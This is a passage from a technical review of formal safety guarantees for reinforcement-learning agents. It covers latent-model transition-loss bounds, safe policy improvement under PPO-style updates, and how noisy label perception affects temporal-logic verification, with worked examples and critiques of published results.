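| first unsafe state | 010 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| second unsafe state | 011 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| codes that belong to no state | the other four | 0 | 6/16 |

The prediction is off by 9/16 in total variation distance, although each individual bit has the right probability. A quarter of the predicted probability goes to codes that mean both "goal" and "unsafe".

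The Wasserstein method predicts each bit from the bits before it. In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/2, and the second is always the opposite of the first. If the second bit is 1, the third is 1 with probability 1/2; otherwise, the third is 0. These rules reproduce the true probabilities exactly.

### Losses on five benchmarks

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on CartPole and four other standard control tasks: MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill; Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing upwards; LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land; and Pendulum. For each task, they verified a discounted probability of failure in the latent model. Failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum. The bound in the table below is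 γL/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.99, which is 99 times the measured transition loss L.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound on the average gap | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

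These bounds are all far above 1, so none of them is informative. A bound of 0.1 would require a transition loss of about 0.001. LunarLander's loss is 130 times as large, and Acrobot's is more than 600 times as large. The failure probabilities in the last column are for the initial state, where the bound is even larger because it is multiplied by the average episode length.

A lower discount factor γ helps only for very short tasks. The bound for LunarLander falls below 1 when γ is below 0.88, which corresponds to runs of about nine steps. For CartPole, γ has to be below 0.71, which corresponds to runs of three to four steps.

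If a model is off by 0.131 in every state, Lobel and Parr's sharper formula still allows an error of 0.93 at γ = 0.99. Some models with this loss do have an error that large, so better algebra alone would not make these guarantees useful. That would require either a much lower loss or more information about where the errors occur.

The variational autoencoder had mostly produced transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues describe these values as upper bounds on the average bisimulation distance, but their theorem multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the bounds are between 20 and 59. They also measured the losses to an accuracy of 0.01, which takes about 33,000 steps by Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplied by 99, this margin alone adds 0.99 to the bound, so even a measured loss of zero would have given almost no guarantee.

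The verified failure probabilities also need careful reading because they are discounted. CartPole's value of 0.032 could mean either that the policy fails at once in 3.2% of runs or that it fails in every run after about 343 steps.

### What the losses do show

The losses are still useful for comparing models. A loss of 0.4 means that, on average, CartPole's latent model assigned a probability of at least 0.6 to the correct next latent state out of 512 possible states. A random guess would have assigned it 0.002. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted return that the latent model predicts with the return observed in the environment. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander, which has the lowest loss, and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. Apart from Acrobot, the tasks with higher losses had larger differences. This is weak evidence that models with lower losses predict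 returns more accurately, since there are only five tasks and their rewards are not comparable.

The measured loss can overestimate the true transition loss, as it does for the patrol robot because of its random crashes. But the two are nearly equal in CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, which simulate deterministic physics and randomize only the starting state. Most of the overestimate there arises when the bound is computed from the loss. Single-step errors may largely cancel, as in the ten-cell corridor, but we can't tell from the loss whether they do.

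A finer encoder does not necessarily reduce the loss. Suppose a robot moves along a line at a constant speed of 1.3 cells per step and is equally likely to be anywhere within its cell. Its exact position, which the encoder discards, determines whether it lands one cell further on (probability 0.7) or two (probability 0.3). The best latent model always predicts one cell and has a loss of 0.3. If the designer halves the cells, the robot moves 2.6 cells per step and the lowest possible loss rises to 0.4. Halving the cells twice more gives losses of 0.2 and then 0.4.

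Making the cells smaller does not reduce the loss because total variation distance counts a prediction that is one cell off as completely wrong. A Wasserstein distance in which neighbouring cells are close together would count it as a small error, but the bound would then need the smoothness condition of Gelada and colleagues. A learned encoder can also choose cells that suit the dynamics better than an even grid does. Training for a low transition loss encourages this, though on these benchmarks it did not bring the loss near 0.001.

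### Training a policy for each room

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of their work on rooms, trains the latent model and the latent policy together, without distillation. The designer supplies a simulator and a map of the rooms and doors. The algorithm combines the Wasserstein autoencoder with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action.

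1. The agent encodes the current state and takes the action with the highest estimated value for that latent state, or occasionally a random one.
2. A buffer stores the transition.
3. The algorithm samples transitions from the buffer and improves the encoder and the latent model, using the Wasserstein objective.
4. It then improves the value estimates, which also changes the encoder.

The value network depends on codes whose meaning changes during training. To keep training stable, the algorithm computes its training targets with older copies of both the value network and the encoder, which it updates slowly.

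The planner chooses among the exit policies using a small MDP whose states record the door through which the agent has just entered a room. Each action selects an exit. The probability of reaching that exit is the exit policy's discounted success probability, which the algorithm computes in the latent model, and the remaining probability leads to a failure state. Discounted values can serve as probabilities here because they multiply correctly across rooms. If the agent spends i steps in the first room and j steps in the second, γ^i and γ^j multiply to γ^(i+j), the discount for the whole route.

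The size of this MDP depends on the number of doors, not on what is in the rooms. The planner has to remember which door the agent entered by, since an exit policy that is safe from one door may lead the agent into a hazard if it enters by another. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the planner needs no other memory to choose the best route for the given exit policies.

A difficulty is that the agent enters rooms differently in training and in use. In training it starts at any of the possible entry positions with equal probability, while the planner's choices send it through some doors more than others. A loss measured in training may therefore say little about the states visited later. The theorem for the whole building bounds the gap from the initial state by

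(entrance loss + K · average transition loss in the rooms) / (ξ(reset) · (1 − γ)).

The entrance loss measures how well the latent model predicts the situation when the agent enters a room, and ξ(reset) is the share of steps at which an episode restarts. The theorem requires training to cover every state the agent can later encounter.

The constant K can be enormous. In the 2024 version, Delgrange and colleagues gave its main factor as the largest ratio between the probabilities of entering at a given state in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With 10,000 states, this factor can reach about 10⁴³ even if no probability changes by more than 1%. The theorem establishes that perfect models of the rooms and entrances give a perfect prediction for the building, but it gives no usable bound when the models are imperfect.

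### Success in the rooms

The first test environment is a grid of nine rooms of 20 × 20 cells each, in which 11 adversaries patrol, chase the agent or wander at random. The agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time. The second is a map for the video game Doom with eight rooms, where adversaries attack the agent and the agent sees the screen image. In each environment, Delgrange and colleagues trained only four latent policies, one per direction, and used them in every room.

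The baseline was a single deep Q-network trained to cross the whole nine-room grid. It had state-of-the-art extensions, extra reward for approaching the target, three lives and a time limit five times as long as in the training rooms. It learned to avoid adversaries more often, but struggled to reach the target. The planner with its four policies reached the target in 55% of runs with one life and in 70% with three. Much of this advantage probably comes from the planner's map, which splits one long task into several short ones. The single network had no map, so the comparison does not show whether latent policies do better than ordinary networks within a room.

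The measured transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid and between 0.32 and 0.48 in Doom. At γ = 0.99, even the bound for the average state is between 32 and 77. Delgrange and colleagues compared the planner's predictions with actual runs. They also tried larger grids and more adversaries without retraining the policies or the room models. The success rates are undiscounted, and the last two columns are discounted at γ = 0.99.

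| Environment | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
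| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In the grid, the predictions are too high by factors of 2 to 760. Delgrange and colleagues call them consistent with the observations, apparently because each lies between the observed value and the success rate. This is a weak test because those two numbers differ by a factor of almost 5,000 for 49 rooms.

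The latent models seem to underestimate how long successful runs take. With nine rooms and three lives, the observed value is 0.010 and the success rate is 0.70, so successful runs have an average discount of about 0.014 and must take at least 420 steps on average. The predicted value of 0.434 is possible only if some runs succeed within 83 steps.

Merged states can cause an error in this direction even if the model predicts the right average duration. Suppose every run takes exactly 423 steps, but the latent model merges the states along the way and predicts arrival with probability 1/423 at each step. The true discounted value is 0.014 and the predicted one is 0.19, because discounting gives the model's early arrivals far more weight than its late ones. This may explain part of the discrepancy in the grid.

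In Doom, the predictions for 8 and 14 adversaries are within about 3% of the observed values. The prediction for 20 adversaries is 26% too high, though still within the reported statistical uncertainty. The latent models are therefore much more accurate than their bounds of 32 or more guarantee, but Delgrange and colleagues could establish this only by running the controller in the environment. The measured losses do not formally cover the harder versions, because additional adversaries change the transition probabilities inside the rooms.

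## Does the guarantee survive when the policy or the representation changes?

A measured loss can become outdated even when no extra adversaries change the environment, because the transition loss is an average over the states that one policy visits. A new policy may visit other states, where the latent model may be badly wrong. This problem arises whenever training continues after the measurement or a designer uses the latent model to search for a better policy. In *Deep SPI* (safe policy improvement), Delgrange and colleagues work out how far a policy can change before the old measurement no longer applies.

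### A reward that exists only in the model

In the first example from *Deep SPI*, the latent model predicts a reward of 20 in part of a region that the current policy almost never enters, although every true reward there is negative. If the policy spends one step in 10,000 in that part and the true reward there is −1, the prediction error of 21 adds only 0.0021 to the average reward loss. But the policy that is best in the model heads for that part, so in the real environment it spends much of its time where the model is most wrong. Searching for the highest predicted return makes this failure likely, because the search favours regions where the model overestimates the reward.

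### States that only the old policy treats alike

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call such failures "out-of-trajectory" and show that the policy itself can cause them. Their agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its position then reveals which signal it saw, so its neural network can discard the signal without losing reward. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushes the agent from one path to the other, the agents often chose the wrong goal and their returns dropped.

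An encoder that keeps only the position after the first move can have a transition loss of 0 under the trained policy, but its latent model would predict certain success for an agent that has slipped onto the wrong path.

The second example in *Deep SPI* has the same cause. In it, s₂ and s₃ share a latent state, and action a₂ earns 2 in s₂ but −2/ε in s₃. If the agent reaches s₃ with probability ε = 0.01 and the current policy chooses a₂ with probability 0.001, the agent sees the reward of 2 about once in 1,000 episodes and the penalty of 200 about once in 100,000. So a₂ looks good in the data long before the agent has any reason to separate the two states. Delgrange and colleagues call the resulting mistake a confounding policy update.

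### How far the policy may move

Their main theorem limits the change in each action's probability. Let c be the largest factor by which the probability of any action grows in any state. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.505, for example, is a factor of 1.01. If c is below 1/γ, then the new policy's return in the environment differs from its return in the latent model by at most

T · (L_R/γ + K·L) / (1/c − γ).

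L_R and L are the reward and transition losses, K limits how much the values of two latent states can differ, and T is the average episode length. The designer measures T and both losses with data from the old policy, so they can compute the bound before running the new one. If the encoder has also changed, the designer has to recompute the losses with the new encoder.

The proof follows the argument from *DeepMDP* with one change. The new policy chooses each action at most c times as often as the old one, so the average error from each step grows by at most a factor of c. The average gap G between the real and latent values then satisfies

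G ≤ c(L_R + γKL) + cγG,

which limits G only if cγ is below 1. Over k steps, a trajectory can become up to c^k times as likely, while discounting multiplies later rewards by γ^k. If cγ is below 1, the product shrinks and distant errors count for less and less. With c = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, it reaches about 5,000 after 100 steps.

T appears here, as in the bound for an unchanged policy, because the theorem concerns the initial state rather than the average state. An upper limit on T is enough, and a simulator with a time limit provides one.

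The theorem also assumes that every episode ends with probability 1, that the encoder detects the end of an episode, and that γ is above 0.5. In continuous latent spaces, nearby latent states must lead to similar rewards and next states under the new policy. The new policy must also give nonzero probability to exactly the same actions as the old one in every state, so a deterministic policy cannot change.

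At γ = 0.99, c must stay below 1/0.99 ≈ 1.0101. The bound already deteriorates well before that limit:

| Largest growth factor c | Multiplier 1/(1/c − γ) |
|---|---|
| 1 (policy unchanged) | 100 |
| 1.005 | 199 |
| 1.009 | 926 |
| 1.01 | 10,100 |

Ordinary training makes much larger policy updates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, usually has a clipping range of 0.1 or 0.2, which is meant to keep the ratio of new to old action probabilities between 0.9 and 1.1 or between 0.8 and 1.2. The theorem allows a factor of 1.1 only if γ is below 0.909, a horizon of about 11 steps, and a factor of 1.2 only if γ is below 0.833, a horizon of about six steps.

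PPO does not strictly keep the ratio of new to old action probabilities within its clipping range either. Clipping removes the incentive to push a sampled action's probability further outside the range, but updates for other samples change the same network and can still move that probability. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports ratios above 4 in practice. According to *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), clipping can also remove the gradients that would bring the policy back within the range.

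Keeping to the theorem's limit makes learning slow. At γ = 0.99, raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least 619 updates, compared with 66 if each update could multiply the probability by 1.1. The transition loss also has to be measured again after each update. To estimate all 619 losses to within 0.001, with 95% confidence in all of them at once, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3.1 billion independent steps in total. A designer who only wants to certify the final policy can skip the intermediate measurements and test that policy on data collected by running it, but then the agent has to run each new policy without knowing in advance whether it is worse.

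### When an update is safe

Applying the theorem to both the new policy and the old one gives the safe-improvement inequality:

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ,

where

ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K·L) · (1/(1/c − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)).

The first fraction accounts for the model's error about the new policy and the second for its error about the old one. The encoder must stay fixed during the update. If the model predicts an improvement larger than ζ, the actual return also improves. Otherwise, the return may fall by at most ζ minus the predicted improvement.

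In practice ζ is very large. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, episodes of 200 steps and c = 1.005, the general formula that Delgrange and colleagues use gives K = 200 for a finite latent space. Even with perfect reward predictions and a transition loss of only 0.001, ζ is about 12,000, although no two policies' returns can differ by more than 200. Reducing ζ to 1 would require a transition loss below one ten-millionth.

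Older methods for safe policy improvement count samples instead of using latent models. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes a common one, which keeps the old policy's probability for every state-action pair with too few samples and optimises the rest freely. This method restricts the policy only where data are scarce, whereas *Deep SPI* restricts it equally in all states. But counting requires a finite set of states that the agent visits repeatedly, which a robot that relies on camera images does not have.

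*Deep SPI* also proves that if the losses are small and c is below 1/γ, most visited states that the encoder maps to the same latent state have similar values under the new policy. The theorem allows a small share of exceptions, and a state as rare as s₃ could be one of them. In that example, it helps that the policy changes slowly. If the model predicts a reward of 2 for a₂ in the merged state, its expected error each time the agent chooses a₂ there is 2 + 2ε. As the policy chooses a₂ more often, the reward loss grows in proportion, and so does the pressure on the encoder to separate the states. This works only once the agent has seen the penalty, because the measured loss is 0 until then.

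### From the theorem to an algorithm

The algorithm, DeepSPI, modifies PPO. For each action the agent took, PPO estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, within the clipping range.

DeepSPI trains a latent model alongside the policy by subtracting the weighted reward and transition prediction errors from the advantage before PPO's clipping, instead of adding them to the objective as separate losses. The policy chooses actions from latent states, so every change to the encoder also changes the action probabilities in real states, and clipping would not limit the changes caused by separate losses. When the errors are part of the advantage, clipping discourages large changes from updates to either the policy or the encoder, though, as in PPO, it does not strictly prevent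 them.

The losses have to describe the current policy, so DeepSPI uses only fresh data. Delgrange and colleagues run 128 copies of the environment for 8 steps each, rather than the more usual 8 copies for 128 steps. This yields the same number of samples from more varied states.

### A maze with two corridors

Delgrange and colleagues designed a small maze to study the confounding problem. Near the start, a random transition takes the agent into the top corridor with probability 0.8 and into the bottom one with probability 0.2. Each corridor has five cells, and every move to the right earns a reward of 1. In the last cell, the agent can also move up, which gives a reward of about 5.3 in the top corridor and about −47 in the bottom one. The agent sees the maze as an image, and its encoder can use up to 256 latent states.

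| Behaviour in the last cell | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Up in the top corridor, right in the bottom one | 8.01 |
| Right in both | 4.8 |
| Up in both | −1.09 |

PPO's encoder merged the two last cells, and its policy always moved right, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI kept the cells apart and reached about 8. These are medians over ten runs.

PPO never made the harmful update described in the theory, which would have led to −1.09. It missed an improvement because its encoder had discarded the necessary information. DeepSPI trained a latent model and used a clipping range of 1/γ − 1, about 0.01, while PPO had no latent model and kept its default range. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the smaller steps.

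### Atari games

The larger test used 57 Atari games with added randomness. With probability 0.3, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, and each game began with a series of idle frames. Delgrange and colleagues compared DeepSPI with PPO and a version of PPO that adds the losses from *DeepMDP*. DeepSPI had the best overall scores. Its transition loss was on average 0.14 lower than that of the *DeepMDP* version (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses did not differ significantly. A DeepSPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

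The theorem gives no bound for the Atari runs, although Delgrange and colleagues describe these results as preserving the method's guarantees. The runs combined γ = 0.99 with a clipping range of 0.1, and for c = 1.1 the denominator 1/c − γ is negative. The scores are good evidence that training a latent model in this way helps PPO, and the lower transition loss suggests that the model is better too, but neither result shows that any particular update was safe.

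In these runs the policy learned from real experience, and the latent model only helped shape the encoder. A variant called DreamSPI trained the policy only on eight-step trajectories that the latent model generated from encoded real states. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below both baselines. Delgrange and colleagues attribute the low score to the small amount of data, since other methods of this kind reuse old experience. DreamSPI is the more relevant test for verification, because a model checker also relies on the latent model's predictions.

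### From return to a temporal-logic specification

In safe policy improvement, "safe" means that the return does not fall by much. A delivery robot can raise its return by taking a faster route on which it crashes more often, if the extra deliveries outweigh the penalty for crashes. Galesloot and colleagues object to the older methods for this reason. They use the dataset to compute worst-case probabilities of meeting a reach-avoid specification, and let the improvement step choose only actions from which a high probability is still attainable. Their method requires a finite environment, a list of its unsafe and target states, and knowledge of which transitions exist.

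*SafeAdapt* (2026) protects a safety property during later training by certifying a region of the policy network's parameters, then projecting every update back into that region. The guarantee held in two grid worlds while the agent adapted to new tasks, but it covers only the distribution of states in the demonstration data.

For discounted reach-avoid specifications, the *Deep SPI* theorem needs little modification. Its last step, from the average state to the initial one, already adapts a proof that Delgrange and colleagues gave for reach-avoid objectives in their work on rooms. If the encoder preserves the labels "goal" and "crash", one can replace the return with the discounted probability of success. The reward loss disappears, K becomes 1 because two probabilities differ by at most 1, and the average gap under the old policy's state frequencies is at most

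γL / (1/c − γ).

When c = 1, this bound is the same as the one for an unchanged policy. For the initial state, it is again multiplied by the average episode length. With episodes of 200 steps, γ = 0.99 and c = 1.005, keeping the gap to at most 0.1 requires a transition loss of no more than about 2.5 millionths, half of what an unchanged policy allows.

The satisfaction probability is not discounted. As γ approaches 1, so does 1/γ, and the policy change that the theorem permits shrinks to zero. This limit reflects a real danger, because a small change to the policy can make a violation much more likely over many steps. Suppose a robot steps left or right with equal probability and enters a hazardous area if at least 550 of its first 1,000 steps go right. The robot enters the area in about 0.09% of runs. If an update raises the probability of stepping right to 0.55, which is within PPO's usual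 range, it enters in about half of runs. At γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away hardly affects the return, but it counts fully towards the probability of satisfying G ¬crash.

If the specification has a time limit of H steps, we can bound the probability of a violation without a latent model. No trajectory of H steps becomes more than c^H times as likely under the new policy, so the probability of a violation within H steps grows by at most that factor. If the old policy crashes within 100 steps with probability 0.001 and c is 1.01, the new policy crashes within 100 steps with probability at most 0.0027. With c = 1.1, the factor is almost 14,000, which makes the bound useless.

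If the policy is updated repeatedly, the satisfaction probability also needs an absolute minimum, because an inequality that lets it fall by 0.001 per update would let it fall by 0.6 over 600 updates. The designer therefore has to compute each new policy's satisfaction probability in the latent model, subtract the error bound, and reject the update if the result is below that minimum.

For general LTL formulas, the policy also depends on the state of the formula's automaton. The limit on c must then hold for every combination of environment state and automaton state, and the losses must be measured on runs where the automaton is updated as the agent moves. The designer must also know that an accepting end component of the latent model corresponds to one in the environment. A low average loss cannot establish this, because a single rare exit destroys an end component. Small policy updates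 also do not remove exits that are missing from the model.

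## What if the agent misreads the labels or cannot see the whole state?

Every bound on a latent model so far has relied on true labels, which Delgrange and colleagues copy into the latent code. But a robot in a warehouse has to infer labels such as "crash", "package collected" or "worker nearby" from camera images, and its classifier is sometimes wrong. The model checker then evaluates the formula on the classifier's labels, although the specification is about the true ones.

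If the recognised labels match the true labels along a whole trajectory, both give the same verdict on the specification. The satisfaction probability computed from the recognised labels is therefore off by at most the probability that the classifier misreads at least one label during the run. For a task with a time limit of H steps and an error rate of e per step, that is at most He. Without a time limit, the verdict can be completely wrong. Suppose a detector falsely reports "goal" with probability one in a million at each step, independently. A robot that stays still outside the goal forever then satisfies F goal with probability 1 according to the recognised labels, although the true probability is 0.

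### One false "package collected"

Suppose a robot must pick up a package and then bring it to the depot, which in LTL is F (package ∧ F depot). The formula's automaton stays in q₀ until it reads "package", moves to q₁, and accepts when it then reads "depot". If the gripper misses the package but the classifier reports it as collected, the automaton still moves to q₁. The policy has learned to drive to the depot in q₁, so the robot goes there without the package. Later correct readings don't repair the mistake, because the automaton never returns to q₀, where it checks for "package".

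A missed hazard is the opposite error. Suppose a robot passes a worker 50 times in a shift and its detector misses the worker 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a shift is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%. If the detector instead fails for a whole shift whenever the light is poor, and this happens on 1% of shifts, the chance is only 1%, but the detector then misses the worker all 50 times. If the misses are spread out so that no shift has more than one, the chance is 50%. The detector's error rate is the same in all three cases, so the designer cannot determine which one applies from its accuracy on a test set of single images.

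### Keeping a belief about the automaton's state

One remedy is to have the agent represent its uncertainty about how far the task has progressed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this for reward machines, the automata that give rewards based on past events, in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. Their agent never sees the true labels, only the output of a fallible classifier or sensor. They prove that its task is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. The state consists of an environment state and an automaton state, and the agent cannot observe the automaton state directly.

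Li and colleagues compare three ways of tracking the automaton:

- The naive method accepts the most likely label at each step and moves the automaton accordingly.
- Independent belief updating stores a probability for each automaton state. At every step, it redistributes these probabilities according to how likely the classifier considers each label.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, to predict the automaton's state from the whole history.

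In the main example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to one pyrite cell containing gold. The naive method rounds this up to 1, so the robot often digs there and heads straight for the depot.

Independent updating avoids the rounding but wrongly treats repeated digs in the same cell as independent chances of finding gold. If the robot digs in a cell that it believes contains gold with probability 0.3, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3. After a second dig in the same cell, that belief rises to 0.51, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7^k. The correct value remains 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or it does not. Agents trained with this method learned to dig in the same place repeatedly.

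*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of this mistake, with a sensor that recognises coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. Only two of the grid's 108 cells contain a machine, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a machine is really there after a detection is only 0.65. If the agent stays in the cell and gets the same reading twice more, independent updating raises the belief to 0.96.

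That number is wrong whatever causes the sensor's errors. If the sensor always misreads a particular cell, repeated readings add nothing and the belief should stay at 0.65. If its errors are independent each time, three detections in a row should raise the belief above 0.9999. The update rule goes wrong because it treats the readings as three separate chances of finding coffee rather than three readings of the same fact.

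*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives a condition under which repeated looks do help. For every observation and every fact, the vision model must give the true answer a higher probability than the false one, by at least some fixed margin. With a margin of 0.2, for example, the true answer must get a probability of at least 0.6. If the agent starts from even odds and multiplies in the odds from ten such looks, its belief in the truth reaches 98%. The looks need not be independent, because each one favours the truth. But the condition is strict, and the pyrite cell that looks like gold violates it.

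### How much noise can these agents tolerate?

Li and colleagues tested their methods in four environments. In one, a car with only a forward-facing camera has to fetch a package and may not run a red light. It cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection, and agents using the naive method often reversed through red lights to save time. In another, a cleaning robot using independent updating often stayed in the entrance hall until the kitchen was probably clean according to its belief. Agents using temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as one with the true labels. In the three environments with image or robot-sensor input, however, the method's network was trained on 2,000 episodes in which the automaton's true state was known at every step. Li and colleagues warn that this training may not work if some of the automaton's transitions are very rare in the data,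 as crashes usually are.

Parac and colleagues use independent updating, but their agent also has to learn the reward machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, samples many possible label sequences from each noisy run and searches for a small automaton that explains most of them, giving more weight to sequences that come up often. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

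They set the noise by how often a reported label is true: always, 90% of the time or 80% of the time. Even the 80% setting requires an accurate sensor, since with two coffee machines in 108 cells, a sensor has to be right about 99.5% of the time for 80% of its reports to be true. In most experiments, only the sensor for the first item in the task was noisy. Under that condition, Prob-IRM solved all three grid tasks at the 90% setting. At 80% it still solved the two easier ones, but its average on a tour of four locations fell because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that ignores the noise did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones.

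At the 80% setting, agents did well on tours of up to three locations, somewhat worse on tours of four, and very badly on tours of five. Parac and colleagues attribute the decline to the shortage of error-free examples. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, all of them are right in 51% of successful tours with three locations and in 33% of those with five.

They also replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The least reliable classifier, which recognised obstacles the agent must not touch, had an average F1 score of 0.59 (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). With these classifiers, even agents that had the correct reward machine performed below the optimum.

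When all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, the learned reward machine did better than the correct one. An episode ends as soon as the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the task being over. With the correct machine, small probabilities of false alarms added up and ended episodes too early. With the learned machine, they added up more slowly. This helps the agent collect reward, but a designer who verifies the policy against the learned machine is checking a different specification from the intended one.

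### Labels learned from success and failure

If no labelling function is available, the agent may be able to learn one from its rewards. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train a label classifier together with a policy that can follow many formulas. The agent sees images and knows the formula for each episode. It receives a reward of 1 when it has satisfied the formula, −1 when it has made satisfaction impossible, and 0 otherwise.

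1. The classifier assigns a probability to each label in every image of an episode.
2. A version of the formula's automaton that works with probabilities reads these outputs and predicts the reward at each step.
3. The algorithm compares the predicted rewards with the real ones.
4. Gradient descent passes the error back through the automaton and adjusts the classifier.

A single task may not contain enough information to learn the labels correctly. If the agent only has to visit an egg and a pickaxe in any order, a classifier that confuses the two still predicts every reward correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A second task that asks for the egg first would expose the confusion, so Pannacci and colleagues train on 10,000 formulas. The table shows the average return, which equals the share of successful episodes minus the share of violations. The last column shows results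 for an earlier method by Kuo and colleagues that also works without known labels.

| Environment and task | Learned labels | True labels | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences of items | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, a sequence while avoiding one item | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, the same with longer, unseen sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Plane with coloured zones, several sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
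| Plane, more sequences at once, unseen | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| Plane, a sequence while avoiding one zone | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

Learning the labels barely reduced performance on most tasks. In the plane, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time, and its mistakes probably did little harm because they tend to occur at the edges of zones, so the agent recognises a zone only slightly too early or too late. The classifier was equally accurate on the task in the last row, but no method learned to avoid the forbidden zone, even with the true labels. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the satisfaction probability, which depends on when the errors happen and on what the policy does.

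This approach still needs correct rewards during training, so a person or program must be able to check whether the agent has satisfied the formula. It also can't always be combined with learning the automaton. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which wrong label estimates leave no reward machine that fits the observed rewards. This always happens when two runs have the same estimated labels but different rewards.

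*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for a labelling function by letting the automaton test the observation directly, with conditions such as "the x-coordinate is above 5". This saves work if the observation contains the relevant quantities. If the observation is a camera image, another component still has to compute the x-coordinate, and its errors replace misread labels as the source of mistakes.

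### Bounds on perception error

None of these methods guarantees a limit on how often the agent will be wrong. Conformal prediction does, without assuming anything about how the classifier works. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes the standard version for classifiers. The designer takes images with known labels and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label. With 999 images and a permitted error of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If the threshold is 0.97, the method returns every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.03 for a new image. This set contains the true label with probability at least 99%, provided the new image comes from the same source as the others.

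A cautious robot can then treat a worker as present whenever "worker" is in the set. But the 99% is an average over all images. If workers appear in only 1% of them, the sets could omit every worker and still meet the guarantee. To prevent this, the designer has to compute a separate threshold from images that show workers. The guarantee also covers only one image at a time, so over 50 encounters the chance of at least one miss can be as high as 50%.

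*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for whole trajectories. In its setting, a neural network estimates quantities such as a car's position from images or laser scans, and a fixed controller acts on the estimates. The designer knows the equations of motion but has no model of the camera.

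1. Run the controller many times and record the true states together with the network's estimates.
2. Divide the state space into regions, since perception may be worse at high speed, for example. For each run, note the largest error in each region.
3. For each region, use conformal prediction to compute an error bound that a new run exceeds there with probability at most αᵢ. The values αᵢ add up to the total permitted risk α.
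4. Compute all states that the car could reach if the errors took any values within these bounds, and check that none of them is unsafe.

With probability at least 1 − α, a new run stays inside the computed sets at every step. This holds however the errors within a run depend on each other, because each run contributes only its largest error per region. But the sample size is now the number of runs. If α is 1% and the designer divides it equally among ten regions, each region needs at least 999 runs for a finite bound. Geng and colleagues therefore choose both the regions and the division of α with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection. On a hill-climbing car with a camera and a small racing car with a laser scanner, this approach produced much smaller reachable sets than a method with error bounds that vary over time.

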